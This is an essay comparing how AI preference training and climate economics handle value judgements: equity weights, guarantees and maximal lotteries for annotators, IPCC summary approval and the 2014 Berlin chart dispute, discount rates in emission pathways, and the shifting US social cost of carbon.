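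Another option is to maximise average benefit while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. In the example, guaranteeing the small group 0.5 rules out X and leaves Y as the best choice. Raising the small group's weight from 30% to just over a third would have the same result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that, in general, a guarantee works like extra weight for whoever would otherwise fall below it. Pearce, Barbier and Markandya's rights for future generations would work similarly in a climate model, since any binding limit on harm to a generation implies a higher weight for it.

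The researchers tested such guarantees on preferences estimated from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. When they maximised average benefit or simulated ordinary preference training, some people did worse than if the model had picked answers at random. A guarantee prevented this, but average benefit fell as the guarantee became stricter. Most of this fall was due to a few people with unusual preferences, much as a few very patient people can dominate an average of discount factors. A developer who guarantees everyone a minimum has to decide whether an extreme view deserves as much protection as a serious need.

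Maximal lotteries don't weight people's preferences by strength of feeling. A maximal lottery is a mix of answers that at least half of people, on average, would choose over any other mix, with ties split evenly. If one answer beats every other, the lottery always selects it, so it would always select X in the table if people chose without error. If three people rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, the lottery selects each answer a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates this rule and recommend it as a replacement for ordinary preference training.

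The closest counterpart to a maximal lottery in climate economics is Millner and Heal's scheme for voting on the discount rate, except that a maximal lottery avoids cycles by randomising. Randomising is easier to accept from a chatbot that answers millions of questions than from a government setting one carbon price. The choice of voters still matters, however. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses the rule to rank AI models and finds that the result depends on which population votes. Among English-language votes, one model beat every other and received all the probability, whereas a mix of populations can produce a cycle, which splits the probability among several models.

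### Different answers for different people

Each of these rules produces one answer, or one mix of answers, for everybody. A chatbot with user accounts can give different users different answers. Suppose half its users get a benefit of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other half get the reverse. Any mix of the two that is the same for everyone gives an average benefit of 0.5. Giving each user the answer they prefer gives everyone a benefit of 1.

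Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a way to train one model that answers differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. The groups can overlap, so a user can be both a nurse and a parent. Each annotator makes only one comparison. With enough data, every group gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole, and groups whose members largely agree can do much better.

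They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They turned the ratings into one simulated choice per person, trained on those choices, and used other ratings to measure the benefit. The worst-served group got about 93% of what its own best fixed mix would have given it (an average distortion of 1.08), compared with 78% under Nash learning (1.28). Even 1.28 is far below the theoretical worst case, but people's tastes in coffee may differ less than their views on abortion or war.

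The test is easy because my choice of coffee affects only me. Separate answers work less well when a user asks for help with something that affects other people, such as writing a misleading advertisement. Climate policy is the extreme case because everyone shares one climate, even though Lang's model can let Africa and the United States charge different carbon prices.

The developer also has to name the groups in advance. Someone whose needs differ from those of every named group gets no guarantee of their own, so choosing the groups is another way of setting weights.

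### A substitute for income

Economists can calculate an equity weight from a value for η and a person's consumption, which they can measure, but preference training has no such measure. The opening example assumed that a benefit of 1 means the same to everyone, which people's choices can't confirm. Suppose a developer rescales each person's benefits to run from 0 for their worse answer to 1 for their better one. A's average is then 0.6 and B's is 0.4, so the majority's choice wins again. Both scales are consistent with people's choices, if they chose without error.

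Asking annotators what they would pay for a better answer reintroduces money. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five annotators. They wanted to distinguish fixing a dangerous medical error from correcting a spelling mistake, which simple choices can't do because nearly everyone would choose the improved answer in both cases. Each judgement took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone, which suggests that the amounts contained information about how strongly annotators felt.

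Whitfill and Slocum assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however many they have. They also divide each annotator's figures by how widely those figures vary. If one annotator offers fifty times as much as another only because they are richer, this cancels the difference, exactly as an equity weight of 50 would. But it also cancels the difference between someone who hardly cares which answer they get and someone whose health depends on it. An economist who knows people's incomes can adjust for income alone, but the spread of someone's figures depends on both how rich they are and how much they care.

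This matters less for their purpose, which is to work out what a single developer wants, but it would matter a great deal if someone used the method to weigh users against each other. The payments were also hypothetical, so annotators lost no money by offering too much.

A developer could still apply the equity weights from climate economics, almost unchanged, when an answer affects people's money. The student who never hears about Pell Grants, for example, is poorer than most other users, and an economist can value the loss in dollars. But income is a poor guide to how much an answer about religion or the tone of a joke matters to someone. Giving poorer users' opinions more weight on those questions would need a different justification, such as making up for their absence from the annotator pool.

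### Choices as evidence of values

Nordhaus took the discount rate from markets partly so that economists wouldn't impose their own ethics on the public. Developers who train models on annotators' choices can make a similar defence. This defence has some force, since the alternative is often that a handful of employees decide what millions of people ought to want.

The defence also faces a similar problem, because an even split between two answers is ambiguous, just as one market rate fits many combinations of δ and η. People may be indifferent, or half may strongly want one answer and half the other. A developer who wants to avoid harming anyone has to distinguish these cases, though one who cares only about the average might treat them alike.

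Market prices do have one advantage as evidence, because people who save too little bear some of the consequences, while annotators are rarely affected by the answers they choose. Whitfill and Slocum cite research showing that preference-based measures often reward length, polish and flattery, sometimes in answers with factual errors. A person reading quickly may prefer such an answer and still be worse off for following it.

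Collecting slightly more information would remove some of the ambiguity. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per annotator can reveal the mix of views in a population when a single comparison cannot. For this to work, the developer has to keep each person's answers together instead of pooling them anonymously. Response time may also indicate how strongly people feel, although a slow answer could equally mean the person found the text hard to read.

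## How the IPCC separates facts from value judgements

An annotator who picks the better of two answers mixes beliefs about facts with moral views in a single choice. The IPCC tries to separate the two by having its authors assess the evidence and leaving governments to decide what to do about it. *Political Context*, by Lidskog and Sundqvist, describes the aim as being relevant to policy but neutral and not prescriptive, and adds that scholars have questioned whether this boundary has held. The answer also matters to other fields, since the IPCC informed the design of a similar panel on biodiversity and some researchers want one for digital technologies (Hughes 2025, *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*).

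### Who writes and who approves

Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988. It assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Hundreds of volunteers carry out the assessments in three working groups, which cover the climate system, the effects of warming and ways to cut emissions.

In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck describes how governments first agree on a report's outline, with chapter titles and suggested topics, and how some have objected to terms such as "fossil fuel" in it. The authors then write on their own, though experts and governments comment on their drafts. For the 2014 report on cutting emissions, the authors received about 38,000 comments and had to record what they did about each one. They learn from the comments which statements some government will find unacceptable. De Pryck notes that authors sometimes censor themselves as a result, and sometimes keep the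 statement and defend it.

Governments only have to accept the full report, which ran to about 2,000 pages in 2014, but they have to approve the 30-page or so Summary for Policymakers line by line. Each sentence goes up on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the authors check the changes against the full report. The sentence passes only if the report supports it and no government objects. When a few delegations object, they and the authors huddle at the back of the room. When many object, the chair sends them to a separate room as a contact group. If they still can't agree, governments can delete the sentence or record an objection in a footnote, which they dislike doing.

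In the Associated Press article *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, who co-chaired another working group, compares this to a pair of valves. Scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments can only move them out. Field thinks this helps explain why the IPCC's findings always sound so measured.

The summary gets this much attention because it is the part politicians use. According to *The Politics of Approval*, its sentences end up in ministers' speeches, the press and international negotiations. Once governments have approved a finding, it is also harder for them to dispute it, and De Pryck considers their approval one of the main reasons policymakers trust the IPCC.

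### Discounting, births and methane

For the 1996 report, Kenneth Arrow, William Cline, Joseph Stiglitz and three colleagues wrote the chapter on discounting. They set out the descriptive and prescriptive approaches and recommended neither. This was honest, since the group included Cline, who had argued for a very low rate, but it gave little guidance to a finance minister who needed a rate.

The chapter on damage in the same volume did use a single method, which valued deaths by national income, and this caused the 1995 dispute. The IPCC had thus handled value judgements in two ways in one report, by describing the options and leaving the choice open, and by making the choice inside a calculation and hoping that readers accepted it.

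The 2014 report went further into ethics than any before it. Two moral philosophers, John Broome and Lukas Meyer, wrote its chapter on social, economic and ethical concepts with about a dozen economists, including Charles Kolstad. In *Philosophy protects the climate*, Broome (2025) says he believes they are the only philosophers to have been lead authors for the IPCC. Meyer wrote about justice, including how far countries are responsible for emissions from long ago. Broome covered how to add up wellbeing across people and time, how to value lives, and what weight to give to cultures and nature.

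Broome also raised a problem that he thinks climate economists have entirely missed. Cutting emissions saves lives, but it also changes how many children people have, and when and with whom they have them. Suppose one policy lets a million people live ten years longer, and another leads to 125,000 extra births of people who each live 80 years. Both add ten million years of life. If the years are equally good, a formula that adds up everyone's wellbeing ranks the two policies equally. But many people think that extending lives is good and that creating additional happy people is neither good nor bad. Modellers who use a fixed population forecast avoid the question by assuming that climate policy doesn't affect births.

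A few sentences on ethics reached the approved summary, including one on equity weights (called "distributional weights" there). Broome concludes that every country, including the United States, has agreed that such weights should apply to benefits and harms, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency therefore broke a national commitment when it left them out of its social cost of carbon.

The approved wording doesn't support that conclusion, because governments agreed only that ethical theories based on social welfare functions imply such weights. Someone can accept that implication without accepting the theories. Approval is also a weak commitment in practice. After the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States put on record that approving the summary did not mean endorsing all the findings.

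The conditional form is still an achievement, because people with opposed values can check and agree on a statement like "if you accept this theory, these weights follow." Governments also approved the statement that economists routinely apply such weights between generations but seldom between people alive at the same time, so a careful reader could spot the inconsistency without the IPCC recommending anything.

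Elsewhere in the same summary, governments turned a value judgement into a technical caveat. The authors had converted all greenhouse gases into CO2 equivalents by comparing their effects over 100 years. Methane warms the planet strongly but lasts only about a decade in the air, so its CO2 equivalent depends on the period chosen. In the IPCC's Second Assessment, a tonne of methane counts as 21 tonnes of CO2 over 100 years and 56 tonnes over 20 years.

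Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records that Brazil wanted to add a sentence from another working group's report acknowledging that the choice of measure involves value judgements. The United States proposed saying that the best measure depends on which aspects of climate change people consider most important. An author replied that a different measure would change the exact figures but not the trend. The governments settled on a statement that all such measures "have limitations and uncertainties". The author was right about the trend, but the open question is how much to care about warming in the next two decades, and the agreed statement wrongly suggests that better data would answer it.

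### Five days in Berlin

Delegates from 107 countries approved that summary in Berlin in April 2014. *A philosopher at the IPCC* (Broome, 2014) gives a participant's account. Broome's group spent three and a half days on one page, which grew to three. The main issue was whether to mention a right to development, as developing countries wanted. One delegate warned the authors that his delegation was close to deleting the whole section. They replied that, without a section, they would no longer be among the summary's authors and could publish whatever they liked in the press. The threat subsided, and the section passed at 1.20 on Friday morning.

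The worst dispute was about charts in which the authors had sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups to show how each group's emissions had changed since 1970. In the latest decade, emissions from upper-middle-income countries had soared. The authors defended the grouping by arguing that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed. Using four groups also kept the countries within each group as similar as possible. Dividing countries only into developed and developing would have hidden the fact that the poorest countries' emissions had stayed low.

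China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and others objected. Raman's *Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting* sets out their case. They objected partly on statistical grounds, because the authors had kept each country in one group for the whole period even though many had become much richer.

For example, suppose two equally poor countries each emit 10 units in 1970. One grows quickly and emits 40 by 2010, while the other stagnates and still emits 10. An author who sorts them by recent income puts the first in the upper-middle group, whose emissions have quadrupled, and the second in the low-income group, whose emissions haven't changed. Every number is correct, but the sorting helps create the pattern, because the first country's growth put it in the upper-middle group. Letting countries change groups would cause a different distortion, since a group's emissions would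 jump whenever a large country joined it.

Their other objections were political. As governments prepared for the 2015 Paris climate talks, the objectors feared that rich countries would use the charts to demand more from the faster-growing developing countries. Raman reports that some developed countries called the information the "weapon" they needed for the negotiations. Other delegates and the authors insisted that the charts were sound science. The authors eventually offered group labels without the word "income", but this failed too.

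On the last night, governments deleted the charts, along with one that grouped countries by region. The Netherlands then proposed a footnote recording its objection to losing even the references to the charts. At about 4:15 a.m., Brazil suggested adding notes to the full report explaining that income groups were relevant to science but not necessarily to policy. Neither proposal succeeded, and governments removed the references as well. The charts remained in the full report and its longer Technical Summary.

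The deletions also hurt some of the countries that had demanded them. One deleted paragraph covered emissions per person, which are highest in rich countries. In *IPCC author slams report, especially summary*, Gupta, who coordinated another chapter, complained that the report unfairly stressed growth in China and other large developing countries, while the summary never mentioned how unequal emissions per person were. Under the consensus rule, governments had removed evidence that both sides could have used. In 2022, governments approved a related finding that the 10% of households with the highest emissions per person account for 34–45% of household emissions worldwide.

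Saudi Arabia led the coalition against the charts, but delegates from other countries also had text removed. Stavins (2014), in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, describes how a contact group took about two hours to cut almost 75% of the section on international cooperation, for which he was largely responsible. Nearly every delegate, from rich and poor countries alike, rejected text that might weaken their position in the UN talks. Many of them were negotiators in those talks, so the IPCC was asking them to approve an assessment of their own work. Stavins calls this an irreconcilable conflict of interest and blames the approval procedure rather than the delegates.

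### Three accounts of what went wrong

That July, the journal *Science* published three articles by researchers who had helped write the report. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of review. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) reports Victor's view that an ideal system would separate diplomats from scientists more firmly, though he can't imagine governments agreeing to it.

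Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political implications of data presentation*, reject this diagnosis as misleadingly simple. They argue that government approval distinguishes the IPCC's work from many other technical reports, and that insulating the authors would probably make the summary less relevant to policy. They wanted scientists and policymakers to talk more, and earlier. Victor doubted that this would have helped, because almost none of the 38,000 comments had hinted at the fight over country data.

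Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx wrote the third article. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), Edenhofer denies that the document became a summary "by policymakers". He argues that the real difficulty is that facts and values are entangled, and that no change of procedure will separate them.

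The income charts support Edenhofer's view. Broome writes that they contained no scientific error and that governments censored them "for political reasons only". He may well be right, but even a chart without errors reflects a decision about what to compare. Who should do more looks different depending on whether a chart shows total emissions, emissions per person, emissions since 1850 or emissions caused by what people consume. Showing several charts side by side would have answered the objection better than deleting one, although under the consensus rule every additional chart gives some government another reason to object.

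Authors have more power in these disputes than they used in Berlin. Broome thought they might have saved the charts by jointly threatening to withdraw their names, but at 4.30 in the morning nobody organised this. De Pryck recounts that governments later nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the final volume of the same assessment. The authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides agreed the next day.

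### Mapping the routes

Edenhofer often compared scientists to mapmakers and politicians to navigators. In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) turn the comparison into a method. They reject the idea that experts should recommend the best policy, since any recommendation depends on disputed values. They also reject the usual alternative, in which politicians set the goal and experts find the means.

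Their objection to the second arrangement comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people can't judge a goal until they know what reaching it involves. Suppose a government wants to stay below 2°C at the lowest cost, and experts recommend a carbon tax and subsidies for renewable energy. Energy companies respond by planting crops for fuel over large areas. Food prices rise, and clearing land for the crops releases more carbon. The government may then want to add food security to its goals or even reconsider the 2°C limit, a question that experts who took the goal as fixed would not raise.

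Edenhofer and Kowarsch propose that researchers and affected groups first define the problem together. Researchers would then map several policy routes that reflect rival goals and moral views, including each route's side effects, and publish the value judgements behind them. They would need to agree that the analysis of each route is sound, but not on which route is best. The public would debate the routes and governments would choose. Researchers would later check what the chosen policies did and use the results in the next report.

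The IPCC already worked partly this way. In 2011 it compared competing visions of how much energy the world should get from crops, and in 2014 it compared several levels of ambition for cutting emissions. Edenhofer and Kowarsch wanted it to go further and describe what the world would look like at 1.5°C, 2°C and 3.5°C of warming. For a full comparison, it would have to merge the working group that studies the effects of warming with the one that studies emission cuts, because the costs of cutting emissions don't show the harm that the cuts would prevent.

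They acknowledge several obstacles. The work is slow, and universities tend to reward narrower research. Some politicians don't want anyone to test the policy they prefer, and many governments would rather not have their past policies evaluated. Governments showed this reluctance in Berlin, where one of the disputed passages was about whether the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, had worked.

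Choosing the routes is a harder problem. Three temperature limits, three discount rates, three ways of sharing the effort and three views about future technology already give 81 routes. No minister will read about all of them, so somebody has to pick a handful. Edenhofer and Kowarsch themselves quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Involving politicians and campaigners spreads this power more widely but doesn't remove it, and groups that can't afford to attend the meetings have no say in the selection.

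A map can also change what people think is possible. The social scientists Silke Beck and Martin Mahony have argued that the IPCC helped make removing CO2 from the air on a huge scale seem like a normal option by presenting so many routes that relied on it.

These are good reasons to be careful about a map of policy options, but the alternatives have the same problems and hide them better. An expert who recommends one policy has also chosen among options, without showing the others. A finding that governments approved in 2022 shows how the method can work in one sentence: the benefits of limiting warming to 2°C exceed the costs unless climate damage is near the low end of the estimates or people discount future damage at a high rate. Stern and Nordhaus could both have agreed with it. A minister can see that the costs would exceed the benefits only if at least one of these conditions held,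 and that the choice of discount rate is an ethical one.

### Fixing a limit and finding the cheapest route

By the time of the Berlin meeting, most of the routes that the IPCC assessed were no longer based on weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the harm from warming. Governments had agreed in 2010 to hold warming below 2°C, and in Paris in 2015 they added an aim of 1.5°C. Modellers took such a limit as given and looked for the cheapest way to meet it.

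Governments seemed to have made the value judgement when they chose the limit, so modellers no longer had to price deaths or decide how much a flood in 2126 matters. A limit also works much like the rights that Pearce, Barbier and Markandya proposed.

The discount rate still mattered, because a model that looks for the cheapest route has to compare spending this year with spending decades from now. Suppose that in 60 years a machine can remove a tonne of CO2 from the air for $200. At a discount rate of 5%, that costs $11 in today's money, so the cheapest route is to postpone any cut that costs more than $11 a tonne now and remove the CO2 later. Changing only the discount rate, to 2%, raises the cost of removal to $61 in today's money, so many more cuts are worth making immediately.

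Johannes Emmerling and colleagues measured the effect in a 2019 paper on the role of the discount rate in emission pathways. In their model, the world had a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 for the century and could exceed it temporarily, as long as it removed the excess by 2100.

| Discount rate | Carbon price today | Temporary excess over the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $21 a tonne | 46% |
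| 2% | $55 a tonne | 16% |

At the higher rate, people later in the century have to remove about 300 billion tonnes more to meet the same limit in 2100. That is several years of the world's current emissions. Emmerling and colleagues recommended lower rates than modellers were using, both to be fair between generations and to be consistent with studies that weigh costs against benefits.

Modellers can defend the higher rate on the grounds that their models partly simulate how energy companies invest, and companies expect returns of 5% or more. As with Nordhaus's market rate, this argument works better for forecasting than for deciding how much to leave to people who are not yet born, but a cost-minimising model uses a single rate for both.

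Most of these models also leave out damage from warming, so they treat exceeding the budget as harmless. The limit stands in for damage, and if it applies only in 2100, a hotter 2070 adds no cost in the model. But extinct species don't return when the temperature falls again. If the removal technology fails or proves too expensive, the people who were supposed to use it are left with the warming.

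When governments met in Berlin, Bolivia pressed for warnings about carbon removal technologies. The approved text states that pathways to low greenhouse gas concentrations typically exceed the target level for a time, then rely on new forests and on burning crops for energy while storing the carbon underground, and that the availability and scale of these methods are uncertain. Readers could therefore learn which technologies the pathways used, but not that a lower discount rate would have made the models use them less.

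Since then, modellers have made the choice easier to see. In 2019 Joeri Rogelj and colleagues proposed designing pathways around the peak temperature and treating any later cooling as a separate, explicit decision. Keywan Riahi and colleagues then compared pathways with and without temporarily exceeding the temperature limit by a large amount, and found that avoiding this requires more investment at first but leaves the economy better off in the long run. The IPCC's 2022 report put pathways that stay close to 1.5°C in a different category from those that go well past it and come back. A government can now reject a large overshoot without knowing anything about discount rates, although the rate still affects when emissions are cut within each category.

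### Unequal futures in the cheapest routes

A temperature limit also doesn't determine who cuts emissions or how rich anyone will be. In a 2024 paper, Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman examined 556 pathways from the IPCC's 2022 report. They found that average income in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, West Asia and the rest of Asia, where about 60% of people live, would still be below the world average in 2050, with similar gaps in energy use and in the consumption of goods and services.

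The 60% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few rich regions pull up the average income and most people could remain below it even while the gap narrowed quickly. The gap in energy use is stronger evidence. A model that minimises the world's total cost places emissions cuts wherever they are cheapest, which is often in poorer countries, and minimising that cost doesn't require leaving those countries more room to grow.

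Modellers reply that the pathways didn't cause the inequality. Most of the income growth comes from shared storylines about population and economic development, which researchers wrote before adding any climate policy. Most pathways use the same middle-of-the-road storyline. Modellers also distinguish where cuts happen from who pays for them. For example, if replacing a coal plant in India is the cheapest option, Europe could pay for it. They also stress that a pathway shows one possible future and is not a recommendation.

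Using one storyline in most pathways is a choice that narrows the range of options the IPCC can present, even though Kanitkar and colleagues' results don't show that climate policy keeps poor countries poor. The argument that Europe could pay has the same weakness as the Kaldor–Hicks test, because it relies on compensation that may never be paid. Without that compensation, the pathway that costs the world least would be expensive for India.

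The IPCC's 2022 summary discloses that most pathways make no explicit assumptions about global equity, and that the IPCC is neutral about the assumptions behind the pathways it assesses. But being neutral about each pathway doesn't make the whole collection neutral. If nearly all the published pathways minimise total cost, a faithful summary of them will mostly cover low-cost futures and include little about fair ones.

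Line-by-line approval does not protect against this. It forces governments to face the value judgements that appear in sentences, and the best passages that result state openly which conclusions depend on them. Delegates can spend days on a phrase about a right to development because they can all see how it might harm their interests. But they don't have to approve a model's discount rate or its storyline about African incomes, even though these may affect poor countries and future generations more than the phrase does.

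Governments agreed on the outlines of the seventh assessment's three main volumes in early 2025, and the authors first met that December. The volume on cutting emissions will have a chapter on future pathways in the context of sustainable development and another on the potential, limits and risks of removing CO2. As in 2022, ethics will not have its own chapter.

An outline leaves authors a lot of freedom, so how much they write about equity will depend less on these titles than on the research available. The IPCC can't assess pathways that nobody has published, so it can only compare low-cost pathways with fair ones if modelling groups produce both in time. Whoever builds a model also chooses its assumptions about how fast poor countries grow, so researchers in those countries should build some of the models themselves, and they would need money and computing power to do it.

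## What governments did with the social cost of carbon

The official US social cost of carbon (SCC) began at $21 a tonne in 2010, fell to $8 or less under the first Trump administration, reached $190 in 2023 and was abandoned in 2025. American agencies generally have to show that the benefits of a major regulation justify its costs, so each change affected how easily they could defend limits on emissions from cars or power plants.

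The table gives the value of a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars. The first row shows more than $21 because of inflation and because later emissions do more harm. The figures for 2017–20 come from a 2019 rule and are in 2016 dollars instead.

| Period | Value per tonne | Discount rate | Whose harm counts | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $32 | 3% | Everyone's | First common figure |
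| 2013–16 | $51 | 3% | Everyone's | New versions of the models |
| 2017–20 | $1–8 | 7% and 3% | Americans' | Narrower scope, higher top rate |
| 2021 | $51 | 3% | Everyone's | Return to the 2016 figures |
| 2023 | $190 | 2% at first, then falling | Everyone's | Lower rate, new research |
| 2025 | None | None | Americans', with few exceptions | Withdrawal |

### A common figure

In 2008 a federal appeals court sent back a fuel-economy rule because the Transportation Department had put no dollar value on the CO2 emissions the rule would prevent. The judges accepted that estimates varied but wrote that the value was "certainly not zero". Agencies then picked their own values. In one rule the Transportation Department used $2 a tonne for harm inside the United States and $33 for harm worldwide, while an Energy Department rule used a range from $0 to $20.

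In 2009 the Obama administration set up the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon to agree on a common figure. The group's *Technical Support Document* (2010) describes how it ran three models, including DICE, with five forecasts of population, growth and emissions. According to Kelleher, 10,000 runs of each combination produced 150,000 streams of damage, and the group discounted each stream at 5%, 3% and 2.5%. The averages for 2010 were $5, $21 and $35, so the discount rate alone made a sevenfold difference. The group added a fourth value of $65, which 5% of the runs exceeded at the 3% rate.

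The group took its rates mainly from markets. Its central rate, 3%, was close to what savers had earned on US government bonds after tax and inflation. It also matched the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance. The group called this approach the "most defensible and transparent", but said it was well aware that choosing a rate was also an ethical decision.

In 2013 the group switched to newer versions of the same models and kept the discount rates and its other inputs the same. This raised its estimate of the social cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 by almost 60%. No other large change in the official figure came entirely from better modelling.

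### Whose harm counts

In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the group and told agencies to follow the 2003 circular, under which they should focus on costs and benefits to people in the United States and discount at both 3% and 7%. The 7% rate is an estimate of what private capital earns. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) reports that a 2019 rule on power plants used values of $8 at 3% and $1 at 7%.

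The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2021) confirms that the models and all the other assumptions stayed the same. Since the central discount rate had already been 3%, nearly all of the fall from about $50 to $8 came from ignoring harm abroad. Raising the rate to 7% then cut the estimate from $8 to about $1.

Defenders of a domestic figure argue that an American agency works for Americans, who bear the cost of its rules. Defenders of a global figure reply that warming abroad also hurts Americans, through trade, migration and political instability, and that American cuts encourage other countries to make their own. The argument about encouraging cuts depends on how much other countries do in response. If a tonne does $8 of harm at home and $51 worldwide, cutting it is worth $51 to Americans only if other countries respond by cutting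 more than five tonnes. The United States emits roughly an eighth of the world's CO2, so most other countries would have to cut their emissions by the same percentage as it does.

The models also left out most of the ways harm abroad reaches Americans, so $8 was probably too low even as a domestic figure. But self-interest alone is a weak reason to use the full $51. The stronger reason is that American emissions harm people in Bangladesh, who should count for their own sake. The 2021 group relied mainly on American interests instead, perhaps because that argument fitted the circular better.

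President Biden restored the group on his first day in office and gave it 30 days to publish interim figures. It reissued the 2016 values, adjusted for inflation, which produced the $51. Neither this increase from $8 nor the earlier decrease therefore involved new research. The group thought the evidence already supported a discount rate below 3%, but left that change for a full update. EPRI (2021), an energy research institute, complained that agencies had sometimes introduced new values in final rules, when it was too late for the public to comment, and that the process since 2010 had made the figure politically unstable.

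### From $51 to $190

The group had still not finished its full update when the EPA published its own in November 2023. The *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) replaced almost every part of the calculation. It used new forecasts of population, income and emissions, a newer climate model, and the average of three new estimates of damage. One estimate added up damage from local data, another calculated it country by country, and the third summarised earlier studies.

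The EPA also changed the discount rate. It kept the Ramsey rule but chose δ and η so that the rate would average 1.5%, 2% or 2.5% over the first decade, in line with market interest rates, and then decline as the future became more uncertain. The central rate was 2% because US government bonds had earned closer to 2% a year after inflation since 2003, down from about 3% between 1973 and 2003.

An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lets us separate the effect of the discount rate from the effect of new research. It reports a rerun of GIVE, one of the EPA's three damage models. At a near-term rate of 3%, the SCC was $78, compared with the earlier $51. At 2%, it was $183, close to the official $190. New research therefore raised the figure by about half, and the lower rate then more than doubled it. The rate accounts for about four-fifths of the dollar increase, though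 it would account for less if we changed the rate first.

The Congressional Research Service's figures show the same pattern. For a tonne emitted in 2030, at a 2.5% discount rate, the official value rose 57%, from $89 to $140. Both comparisons probably overstate the role of research slightly, because the older discount rates stayed constant while the EPA's decline over time.

In GIVE, the 2% rate corresponds to a δ of 0.2% and an η of 1.24. That δ is nearly as low as Stern's, but the modellers reached it by fitting bond yields and growth forecasts, not by arguing that future people matter almost as much as we do. In the Cato paper, other values from the literature gave an SCC between $39 and $279.

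Scientists received the report well. In peer review comments that the EPA (2023) published with its replies, the economist Maureen Cropper called it "a huge advance". Karen Fisher-Vanden found it sound but noted that some of the people who had recommended the new approach had also produced the estimates, and that a different team might have done the work differently. Catherine Kling urged the EPA to state prominently that the figure was incomplete, so that the next update would not look "politically motivated". The EPA did so in the first paragraph of its summary.

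### Why the EPA kept to market rates

Heal, Kaufman and Millner (2023), in *Discounting the Distant Future*, objected that the EPA had avoided the ethical question. Some of their criticisms apply even if discount rates should be based on markets. Few traded investments last longer than a few decades, so the EPA fitted a simple model of consumers to the yield on ten-year bonds and extended it for centuries. Many other models would fit the same yields but give different rates for the distant future. The EPA's model also explains the prices of riskier investments poorly, and the agency left those investments out when it chose its rates.

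Their deeper objection is that market rates leave out people not yet born. In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, only 5% of the economists thought market data alone were enough to set a long-term rate. Heal and colleagues proposed that the EPA instead take the experts' ethical views from that survey, combine them using several of the available methods, and publish the range of results. The EPA already published values at three discount rates, so reporting a range need not have made its final table any longer.

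But they also sympathised with an agency whose work is "highly scrutinized and litigated". A company that sues over a regulation can ask why the agency chose its discount rate. If the agency took the rate from bond yields, it can point to public data and the budget office's guidance. If it used a survey of economists' moral views, it would have to explain why those economists should speak for the country and which method of combining their views was correct. The courts had also given agencies reason to stay close to the accepted method. In 2016 an appeals court upheld an Energy Department rule on commercial refrigerators that relied on the interagency SCC. In 2020 a federal court in California struck down the repeal of a methane rule, partly because the government had counted only domestic harm.

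This is a good defence of using market rates in a regulation, but it doesn't show that they are the right rates. Using them also makes the value placed on future harm depend on the bond market. Zito Guerriero and colleagues note that interest rates have risen in recent years, so estimates based on them should fall. An agency that followed the EPA's method consistently would then have to give less weight to a flood in 2126, even though neither the flood nor anyone's view of future people had changed.

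The EPA could have kept its central estimate and added a second one based on ethical views. Readers would then have known how much the estimate depended on using markets rather than ethical views, and the agency could still have relied on bond yields in court.

### The withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump disbanded the interagency group again and withdrew its estimates. He told the EPA to consider removing the SCC from all federal decisions on permits and regulations. Nine days later the Transportation Department stopped using it, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon, Reverts to 2003 Circular A-4*.

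Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued the detailed instructions on 5 May. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) announced that the government no longer had a uniform estimate and that agencies would need one in "few to none" of their decisions. Where a law required agencies to consider emissions, he told them to do the minimum and normally count only harm within the United States. If an appeals court required them to put a dollar value on the harm, they were to ask the Justice Department whether they could decline to follow the ruling in other cases. The White House still listed the memo in July 2026, the latest available evidence of its status.

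Clark's main reason for giving no figure is that the figures are too uncertain and would mislead the public. That is a poor reason, because a benefit without a dollar value is easily left out of a comparison with costs that have one. The appeals court made much the same point in 2008. A wide range would convey the uncertainty better than no figure.

Clark lists eight uncertainties. One is whether emissions are changing the climate at all, a question scientists settled long ago. Others, such as future population growth, are hard to predict. The last is the choice of discount rate, which more research can't settle.

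Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped create the first official SCC, told the New York Times that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy, as Friedman reported. The Cato paper argues that the SCC always depended on both. It is right about the discount rate, but its own results show that facts matter too, since new research raised the SCC by about half with the near-term discount rate unchanged.

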